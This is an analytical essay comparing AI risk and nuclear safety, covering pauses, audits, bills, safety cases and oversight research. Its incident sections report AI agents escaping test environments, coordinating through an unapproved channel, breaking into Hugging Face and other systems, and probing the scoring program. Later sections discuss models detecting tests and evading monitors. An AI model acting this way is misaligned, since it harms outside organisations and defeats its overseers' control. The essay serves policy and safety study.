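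A sacrifice that a company makes alone is better evidence. On 30 November Anthropic announced that it had put off training its next model from November until at least January. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Google had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October. But Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading that day, so its investors do not seem to have thought the delay expensive.

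A second objection comes from people who believe the warnings and ask why companies keep building AI if the danger is real. Amodei (2026) answers in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a pause would let authoritarian states build AI first, that the benefits are too great to give up, and that he believes AI can be built safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds no explanation of why Amodei thinks safety is achievable, or of how he would discover that it was not. The designers of the Chernobyl reactor would presumably also have stopped if they had believed it would explode, so a promise to stop offers little protection without a way to discover the danger.

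### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could carry out cyberattacks in a closed environment. About 1,200 agents were supposed to work in isolation. METR later investigated and found that they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unapproved channel, and that about 700 of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Axios reports that the agents had reached the open internet and also broke into at least one other company, Modal Labs.

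Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI worked that out on 20 July, a week after the attack ended. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, it then shut down the service that ran its training environments. It told the public the next day.

OpenAI said the agents attacked in an attempt to score higher on the test. METR concluded that their main aim was to find out how the scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers. Either account could be true without the agents having wanted power or freedom. Amodei adds that some agents sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and accepts that nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally".

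On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during evaluations that staff had set up wrongly. In September OpenAI said it was investigating several incidents from the summer in which its agents had behaved unexpectedly on American government websites. Teknisk Ukeblad reports in *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene* that in one incident the agents found developers' keys that gave access to data at the Department of Education, but took only public information. Transluce, an evaluation company, said that agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried and failed to break into one of the department's sites. OpenAI has not confirmed this, and the department found no sign of any effect.

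By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. That number depends on how hard the company looked as well as how often its agents misbehaved. It had not looked in the same way before the breach, so these disclosures don't show whether such behaviour is becoming more common.

### Were these precursors?

Whether these incidents were precursors depends on what severe accident they could have led to. In one plausible sequence, agents act beyond their task, escape their closed environment, break into other systems without their developer noticing, and establish themselves where nobody can shut them down. To cause a severe accident, they would also need the ability to do great damage from there.

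| Step | Hugging Face, July | Government websites, summer | OpenAI training run, September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acting beyond the task | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Getting out of a closed environment | Yes | None known | Limited internet access |
| Breaking into outside systems | Yes | Attempted, according to Transluce | None known |
| Developer unaware | For about a week | Unclear | No, OpenAI stopped the run |
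| Running where nobody can stop it | None known | None known | None known |
| Serious harm | None | None known | None known |

The Hugging Face breach contains the first four steps and is a precursor in the ordinary sense of the word. Rating it the way the Nuclear Regulatory Commission rates a stuck valve, by the chance that the remaining safeguards would have failed too, is harder because nobody has the records needed to estimate the odds. As an illustration with invented numbers, if agents that break into a company had a 1 in 50 chance of establishing themselves beyond anyone's reach, and then a 1 in 100 chance of doing catastrophic damage, the combined chance would be 1 in 5,000. That would put the breach above the commission's threshold for an important precursor.

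The last steps may also have been missing for a different reason. At a nuclear plant, equipment and people keep a stuck valve from leading to a meltdown, and either might fail on the day. In July, the agents may not have been capable enough to do catastrophic damage, in which case the chance of it was close to zero however many safeguards failed.

The 1977 incident at Davis-Besse shows why this is only partly reassuring. The core survived the stuck valve because the reactor was running at 9% power, and Bert Dunn warned about what the same mistake would do at full power. Amodei makes a similar argument. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm as badly behaved as OpenAI's, but more capable, could take over a large share of the internet's computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

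Dunn had much firmer grounds than Amodei. He knew that identical reactors ran at full power every day, and he could calculate how much heat their fuel would give off. Amodei has to guess how quickly capability will grow, whether more capable agents will misbehave in the same way, and whether defences will improve in the meantime. His figure of 6 to 12 months is therefore an informed guess rather than a calculation. Even so, agents have already been observed misbehaving, which corresponds to the stuck valve in Dunn's case, and AI companies are trying hard to make agents more capable, which corresponds to running the reactor at full power.

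### Misconfigured tests

The milder reading is that these were badly run tests. Anthropic's three break-ins happened in evaluations with faulty settings, and the model in OpenAI's September training run got internet access through a configuration error. The agents in July were taking a hacking test, so they were doing what someone had asked them to do, but in the wrong place. Alberto mentions "good old-fashioned industry-wide negligence" as a possible explanation for the year's break-ins. On this view, the companies need competent security staff, and the incidents provide no evidence about machines escaping human control.

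Much of this is right, and it explains how the agents got out, but not why hundreds of them attacked companies unrelated to their task or why they cooperated through a channel nobody had given them. Reactor accidents also began with misconfigurations. At Three Mile Island, someone had left two feedwater valves shut, but that was only part of the cause.

OpenAI's own tests in the autumn are further evidence against the milder reading. The company told teams of agents to try to escape from its research environments. According to its statement in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found and used configuration errors and previously unknown software flaws to escape, move between systems and reach the internet. A company that had configured everything correctly could therefore still have lost control of them. However,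 OpenAI also said it found no route to the internet that agents could easily exploit while hiding from its monitoring.

### What the companies did

The companies stopped some of their work four times in five months.

| Pause | Length | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: one kind of training for models it meant to release | Two weeks | Hugging Face breach, and signs that its Astra model was dangerously good at cyberattacks |
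| OpenAI: its largest planned training run | Until 28 August | The same |
| OpenAI: training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days, to 1 October | A model reached the internet |
| Anthropic: training of its next model | At least six weeks, to January | A higher standard of safety, with no incident |

None of these was a complete stop. During the summer pause, OpenAI resumed some work under tighter controls and tested its safeguards on smaller training runs before starting the largest one, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. Anthropic's smaller research projects also continue.

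The pauses led to repairs. OpenAI fixed the flaws that its agents had found, including one in a data compression tool that many websites use. Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to protecting them and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems, according to UA.News. With that many problems to fix, Anthropic's systems were not in good order before this work began.

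Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in late September that OpenAI had also shelved the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within the limits of its authority in internal tests. Zvi notes in *AI #195* that OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra instead by 19 November. The decision cost OpenAI a few weeks of sales. The plant designers at Babcock & Wilcox never reached a similar decision about Dunn's memorandum.

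In the same month, Amodei announced that Anthropic would not use a model that advances the frontier for research on making later models more capable until 14 days after training it. He wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. He compares the wait to a control rod in a reactor, but it works more like delayed neutrons. A control rod lowers k, whereas a wait lengthens the time between rounds of research without changing the number of further improvements. If a round takes six months, a 14-day wait makes it 8% longer, and a wait of 60 to 90 days makes it a third to a half longer. Anthropic's older models can continue the research during the wait.

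Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, is scathing about Anthropic's 14-day wait in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He compares it to a driver in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 when he ought to stop. Häggström supposes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of models separate today's systems from very dangerous ones. Six waits would then delay the danger by 12 weeks. The arithmetic is hard to fault, but Anthropic presents the wait as an experiment, and it is easier to extend an existing wait than to introduce one in a crisis.

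### Evaluators, auditors and laws

Outsiders have started to check some of this work. In a pilot review, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. Agents could have used one to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, The Straits Times reports in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes. In October Anthropic agreed to an assessment by METR, which reported a month later that AI help was making the company's models improve nearly twice as fast, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

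No reactor manufacturer in 1972 gave outsiders access on these terms. But Zvi thinks neither company has given its evaluators the full access an employee has, because both have trade secrets to protect. The evaluators also have no power to stop anything. They can report a fault, as Carlyle Michelson did to Babcock & Wilcox, but the company decides what to do.

President Trump rejected a slowdown, but about two weeks later, on 29 September, he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee responsible for safety. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in December the White House office in charge of the accord gave frontier developers until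 the end of the month to hire their auditors.

State law is binding but requires less. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes the largest developers publish how they manage catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents to the state. Zvi complains that Anthropic wrote one set of rules to satisfy this law and kept another for its own use. If so, a regulator reading the first set would learn little about how the company makes decisions.

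The response came earlier than in the reactor cases. Nobody had died, and within five months companies had paused training, withheld a model and let in outside reviewers. Before Three Mile Island, a comparable near miss had led to a few internal memos. This is some evidence for Kraus's 2025 argument that visible trouble on the way to superhuman AI might prompt society to act. Yudkowsky and Soares had anticipated that argument and replied that people are not good at responding to shocks.

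The comparison also makes the companies look better than they should. Except for Anthropic's delay, each pause followed an incident, and the company that had caused the incident decided when it was safe to resume. In his newsletter *Import AI 473*, Anthropic co-founder Clark (2026) likens American strategy to spending everything on a faster engine and nothing on seatbelts, headlights or brakes. The accord came eight days later and added an inspector, but no way to slow or stop AI development.

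Three bills before Congress would add them. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before each release, which Hashim and colleagues say the administration already expects in practice. The SAFE AI Act, the only one with sponsors from both parties, would put government evaluators inside the companies and let the regulator limit how fast capabilities grow. The commerce secretary could order an emergency halt almost at once, but most of the bill's other measures would take effect 18 months after it passed, which would be too late for the swarm Amodei predicts, if he is right.

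## Where AI systems differ from reactors, and which safety methods carry over

The bills before Congress would give AI a regulator with some of the powers that the NRC has over reactors. Nuclear engineers developed their safety methods for machines that they understood physically and that stay in one place for decades. AI differs on both counts. Some of the differences make precaution more urgent, while others make it harder to carry out or less necessary.

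### Equations and tests

Physicists could calculate roughly how big Chicago Pile-1 had to be before they built it, and engineers can calculate a reactor's decay heat before it has ever run. AI developers can predict some averages, such as how well a larger model will guess the next word of a text. But they cannot calculate whether the model will be able to break out of a closed test environment, or whether it will try, so they have to build it and test it.

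Reactor engineers can use correct equations to predict what happens in conditions nobody has tried, whereas AI developers learn from a test only about conditions much like those in the test. A jump to a far more capable AI system is therefore riskier than a comparable jump would be with a reactor, which is a reason to take small steps and test after each one. Reactor engineers also needed tests when their calculations became too complicated to trust, as with emergency cooling, but they knew which quantities to measure.

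The safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf instead concludes from the lack of a theory that regulators should concentrate on harms that AI already causes. In *How AI Can Be Regulated Like Nuclear Energy* (2023), she writes that physicists had studied nuclear catastrophe in detail since the Manhattan Project, but that nobody has scientific evidence of how or when AI with general human-level abilities would emerge, if it ever does. Her argument doesn't show that the danger is small, but it does weaken the case for any particular limit, because without knowing the mechanism, nobody can say whether a 60-day wait between models is too long or too short.

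### A machine that can recognise a test

A reactor behaves the same way whether or not an inspector is watching. Researchers have found that advanced AI models can often distinguish a test from ordinary use, and that some behave better when they detect a test. A clean test result is therefore weaker evidence that a model is safe.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one model in ten has a dangerous tendency and that a test reveals it nine times out of ten. A model that passes has about a 1% chance of having the tendency. If dangerous models recognise four tests in five and behave well in those, the test reveals the tendency only 18% of the time. A model that passes then has about an 8% chance of having the tendency, only slightly lower than the 10% chance before the test.

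Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem, because operators who sleep on duty can wake up for a visit. This is one reason to have resident inspectors. AI companies can likewise monitor their models in ordinary use, although a model might recognise the monitoring. Tests of ability are harder to defeat than tests of behaviour. If experts train a model to carry out a cyberattack and it still fails, it probably can't carry one out, unless it resisted the training.

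This difference strengthens the case for precaution, particularly for restricting what a system can access. Keeping a model off the network protects people whether or not it can detect a test.

### Fuel and files

Inspectors can count fuel rods and weigh uranium, and a power station cannot move. A trained AI model, by contrast, is a set of files that a thief could carry out on a disk. Once somebody has published or stolen them, nobody can recall every copy.

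Some researchers would therefore control the chips that train and run AI, much as governments control uranium. Hatz reports that Sastry and colleagues support this because chips are physical objects and only a few companies make the most advanced ones. They also see limits to the comparison, since chips give off no radiation for a detector to find and releasing a trained model has no close nuclear equivalent. Baker, who studied how arms treaties are verified, thinks the difficulties could be reduced to a level that nuclear inspectors have handled before, provided governments focus on hardware and develop verification methods in advance.

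Secrecy gives an AI developer only limited protection against rivals. In Hatz's review, Ord cites Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project to argue that key ideas would leak even under wartime security. Rivals would stay close behind, leaving a developer little time for safety research it had put off until the last moment.

Copying can also make AI safer, because a developer that keeps a model on its own computers can correct or withdraw every copy in a day. The Soviet Union needed years to refit its RBMK reactors. Precaution is therefore most valuable before a company publishes a model's files and when protecting those files from theft. It is less urgent while the developer can still switch the model off.

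### Models that last months

Utilities learn about a reactor design over decades, but AI companies replace their models within months. One model's good record provides little evidence about a much more capable successor.

Yet some kinds of evidence accumulate far faster for a popular AI model than for a reactor. If people use the model a billion times without a certain kind of failure, and would have noticed one, then the 3/n rule that limits claims about meltdowns puts the failure rate below about 3 in a billion. Such rapid evidence weakens the case for precaution against everyday harms, because a developer can quickly find and fix problems. But the billion uses don't provide comparable assurance about what a new ability will make possible, and each new generation of models needs its own precautions.

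AI models are also harder to license because they are soon replaced. An 18-month review, which President Trump ordered for new reactors, would take longer than many models stay in use. A regulator could instead license a company's computers, staff and procedures for models up to a certain level of ability. Similarly, American reactor operators may change a plant without new approval if the change stays within the limits assumed in the plant's safety analysis.

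### An accident without a second attempt

Reactor safety improved partly through trial and error. The worst accidents contaminated a region, and engineers elsewhere learned from them. The AI accident that Yudkowsky and Soares fear would end human control for good, so nobody could use its lessons to make later systems safer.

Sceptics can reply that most AI accidents won't be irreversible. The Hugging Face breach did little damage, and OpenAI fixed many of the flaws that let its agents escape. This difference from reactors therefore strengthens the case for precaution more than any other, but only for people who think an irreversible accident is realistically possible. It doesn't strengthen the case for rules against ordinary AI failures.

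Manhattan Project physicists also considered an irreversible accident. In the summer of 1942, about eight of them met at Berkeley to discuss the atomic bomb. Edward Teller asked whether the bomb's heat could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. Fusion would release more heat, which might make more nuclei fuse until the whole atmosphere had burned.

Robert Oppenheimer, who later directed the Los Alamos laboratory, took the question to his superior, Arthur Compton. Meanwhile Hans Bethe, an expert on fusion in stars, worked on the calculation and found the reaction "just incredibly unlikely", as he recalled in a 1991 interview that Horgan published in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. Emil Konopinski then made a fuller calculation at Los Alamos. The best-known version is LA-602, a report he wrote with Teller and Cloyd Marvin in August 1946, a year after the first bomb test.

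The three physicists compared how fast fusion adds energy to hot air with how fast the air loses it, over a wide range of temperatures (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024, *Manhattan Project astrophysics*). Electrons in the air lose energy as X-rays, which escape because air is transparent to them. If the air always loses energy faster than fusion can supply it, the reaction dies out however it starts.

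Nobody had measured how often nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the physicists exaggerated the danger wherever they were uncertain. They assumed each reaction released 17.7 million electronvolts, the yield of the most energetic reaction they considered likely. In their most pessimistic calculation, they assumed nuclei fused every time two touched. They also assumed all the energy stayed where the reaction released it, although fast particles would carry some of it away. Even on these assumptions, the air lost energy at least 1.6 times as fast as it gained it.

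The margin was that narrow only at around 100 billion degrees, whereas a bomb heats air to a few million. Heating enough air to 100 billion degrees would have required completely fissioning more than a thousand tonnes of uranium or plutonium, while the first bomb fissioned about a kilogram. Electrons would also lose energy by scattering light, which the physicists counted as another safety factor, according to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*.

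### Compton's disputed limit

In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview in which Compton said it would be better to accept Nazi rule than to risk the end of humanity. She also reported that he had set a limit on that risk. According to Nautilus, the project was to go ahead only if the chance of igniting the atmosphere was below three in a million. Horgan gives Buck's figure as slightly less than one in three million, nine times smaller.

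Bethe said that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton and that there had never been such a limit, because ignition was "simply impossible". The interview itself may also be unreliable, since Nautilus reports that many of Compton's quotations repeat his 1956 memoir almost word for word.

Bethe had been more guarded soon after the war. Time reported that he told a Senate committee that igniting the air or sea seemed "extremely unlikely". The 1946 report also ended cautiously, noting the "absence of satisfactory experimental foundations" and asking for more work. In the early 1950s Oak Ridge built an accelerator to measure the reactions, and Wiescher and Langanke report that nitrogen nuclei fused less readily than Teller's group had assumed.

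A specialist warned that an experiment might end the world, and his colleagues could show that he was wrong before anyone ran it. The work took a few physicists some weeks or months and did not delay the bomb. Even a strong opponent of regulation could support this kind of precaution.

### A Compton constant for AI

Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who campaigns on AI risk, proposed in 2025 that AI companies calculate a similar figure. He calls it the Compton constant, the probability that people lose control of highly advanced AI. His own estimate was about 90%.

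The atmospheric calculation worked because the physicists could replace each unknown quantity with a limit. They didn't know how often nitrogen nuclei fuse, but they knew how large the nuclei are and how much energy fusion can release. Nobody knows a comparable limit for how persuasive an AI system could become, or for how many ways out of a computer network it could find. A Compton constant calculated today would therefore be closer to an opinion than to the result in LA-602, whether it came out at 90% or one in a million.

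Developers may still be able to show narrower limits on what a model can do. They can show that a model on an isolated computer cannot send its own files over the internet, or that it has too little computing power to run a thousand copies of itself. These arguments no longer hold once the developer connects the model to a network or gives it more chips, so the developer would have to repeat them for each use.

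In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels, Baek, Tegmark and a colleague studied whether a weaker AI system can supervise a stronger one. They had language models play games in which one side tries to get away with something and the other tries to prevent it. They rated the players on the Elo scale from chess, where a player with a 400-point advantage wins about ten games in eleven.

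They mainly studied nested oversight, in which a trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which then supervises a stronger one still. Adding steps narrows the gap in ability at each one, but every step has to succeed. In one of their examples, the calculated chance of success is 15% with one step, 18% with two and 16% with three. The table shows their estimates for four games when the supervised system is 400 points stronger in general ability.

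| Game | The supervisor's task | Chance that oversight succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the hidden killer among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Find a deliberate fault in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played story | 9.4% |

These percentages are not estimates of the chance of losing control of a real AI system. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that in Wargames, a model only describes its escape and a third model decides whether it worked. In Debate, they assume that the debaters argue honestly against each other, but advanced systems might cooperate to deceive the judge.

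The differences between the games are more useful. In Debate, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters gained almost nothing. In Backdoor Code, greater capability helped the side hiding the fault more than the side looking for it. A developer could use such results to choose supervision methods that improve as AI does, even if the percentages in the table are wrong.

### Licences and the burden of proof

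To get a licence to run a reactor, a nuclear operator has to convince the regulator that the plant is safe enough. In 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed licences for AI models above a certain level of ability. Khlaaf found this inconsistent, because Altman also called the European Union's AI Act over-regulation and said that OpenAI's existing systems were not high-risk.

She would apply nuclear-level rigour to those existing systems. Nuclear regulation covers every component down to the concrete, because small failures can combine into a catastrophe. As a software example, she cites a tiny timing fault that contributed to the 2003 blackout in north-eastern America. She argues that if companies cannot prevent today's discrimination, disinformation and cyberattacks, they are not ready to control anything more dangerous.

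Three Mile Island supports her point about small failures, since the accident began with a stuck valve and two closed ones. The 2026 break-ins do too, because some began with configuration errors that a careful safety engineer might have caught. But a company could remove every discriminatory answer from a chatbot without learning anything about how to keep agents inside a closed environment. Regulators need to know which small failures can lead to a large one.

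Khlaaf opposes a general licensing scheme because AI systems consist of ordinary hardware and software. A law broad enough to cover them could require licences for much of computing and restrict the technology to a privileged few. Lawmakers can partly avoid this by licensing only the few companies whose training runs exceed a high threshold, but they would need to revise that threshold regularly as algorithms improve.

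Nuclear regulators also assume the main danger begins with operation, since a reactor without fuel cannot melt down. AI can do damage during testing, as in the Hugging Face breach, so a licence required only before a model's release could come too late. The closer equivalent of loading fuel is when a developer first gives a capable model tools and a computer to work on.

The burden of proof is reasonable only if somebody can meet it. Requiring developers to prove that AI can never escape control would amount to a ban, but an engineer can try to show why a particular model cannot leave a particular network.

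### Safety cases and layered defences

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. British nuclear operators have to write them, and Britain extended the requirement to offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988. The writer states a claim, divides it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each one, so a critic can see which evidence the conclusion depends on.

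In *Safety Cases* (2024), Joshua Clymer and colleagues describe four ways an AI developer could argue that a system is safe: it is unable to cause a catastrophe, outside controls would stop it from causing one, it is trustworthy although it could do harm, or credible AI advisers judge it safe. As models improve, the argument from inability will fail first. The argument from trustworthiness is weakened most when models can recognise tests.

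A safety case could cover training as well as release. When OpenAI resumed training in October 2026, outside reviewers had not verified its repairs. A safety case would have presented each repair as a claim with its evidence, so readers could have asked whether training should wait for outside verification. A safety case would also have answered part of Zvi's complaint that Amodei never explains why he thinks safety is achievable.

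But a safety case can be a formality. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people aboard died. Its safety case had been finished the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people preparing it had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and they missed the hazard that probably destroyed it. Safety cases therefore need reviewers with the skill and authority to reject them, and AI has few such reviewers outside the companies that build it.

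Layered defences carry over more easily. Reactors have fuel cladding, a steel vessel and usually a containment structure, so that one failure doesn't release radioactive material. An AI developer can similarly restrict a model's access, have a second system monitor its actions and require a person to approve the most dangerous ones.

An AI system's layers of protection, like a reactor's pumps, must not all fail for the same reason. If three monitors each miss one attack in ten and fail independently, all three will miss the same attack only one time in a thousand. If they are copies of the same model, an attack that gets past one may get past them all, and the combined failure rate could stay at one in ten. Companies that use their own models to monitor their own models should therefore add a different kind of check, such as a network that blocks outgoing connections.

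### Numbers without failures

Engels and colleagues want figures for AI oversight like the numerical limits for other dangerous technologies. They cite an American limit of one fatality per 100,000 hours for aircraft and the NRC's limit of one core damage event per 10,000 reactor-years.

Their formula implies that such a limit would be hard to meet. To fail only once in 10,000 contests, a supervisor would need an advantage of 1,600 Elo points, roughly the gap between the world chess champion and a weak club player. If there were five nested steps, each could fail only about once in 50,000 times to keep the overall risk within the same limit. Nothing in their experiments comes close, though developers could give the supervisor advantages that a chess player doesn't have, such as reading a model's working or running the same test many times.

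*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), by Anna Katariina Wisakanto and colleagues, takes its methods from the nuclear and aerospace industries. An assessor goes through a system's abilities, knowledge and access, traces how each could lead to harm, and estimates the likelihood and severity of that harm in broad bands. The assessor also records the evidence and assumptions behind each estimate. Bands reflect uncertainty better than a single figure does, but they still rest on judgement where there are no failures to count.

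Critics object that such estimates look like measurements even when nobody has measured anything. The summary of the Reactor Safety Study had this problem, even though reactor engineers had far better data on valves and pumps than AI developers have on any of their safeguards. A false number can also increase the danger. Using a model of technology races that Hatz describes, Stafford and colleagues found that investing in safety can raise the risk if it encourages developers to release immature systems sooner.

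The calculation may also be wrong. Shortly before the first bomb test, a colleague asked the mathematician Richard Hamming to check some arithmetic on whether the bomb would ignite the atmosphere. Hamming found the arithmetic correct but said he could not vouch for the formulas for how nuclei react, which no experiment had tested at those energies. His colleague replied that he had only wanted the arithmetic checked.

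In "Probing the Improbable" (2010), Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg turned this worry into a formula. The probability of disaster is the sum of two parts. The first is the calculated probability multiplied by the chance that the argument is sound. The second is the probability of disaster if the argument is flawed, multiplied by the chance that it is flawed. Suppose a safety argument puts the risk at zero but has a 1 in 100 chance of containing a serious error, and the chance of disaster given such an error is 1 in 100. The overall risk is then 1 in 10,000. A developer who claimed a risk of one in a million would have to be much surer that the argument was sound.

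This objection is strong against using a total probability of catastrophe to approve an AI system, but weaker against using numbers that a developer can check. For example, a company can plant a thousand known attacks in its logs and count how many its monitors miss, or hire outsiders to try to break out of a closed environment and record how often they succeed. A regulator could set limits on those failure rates now and require the company to stop when it exceeds them.
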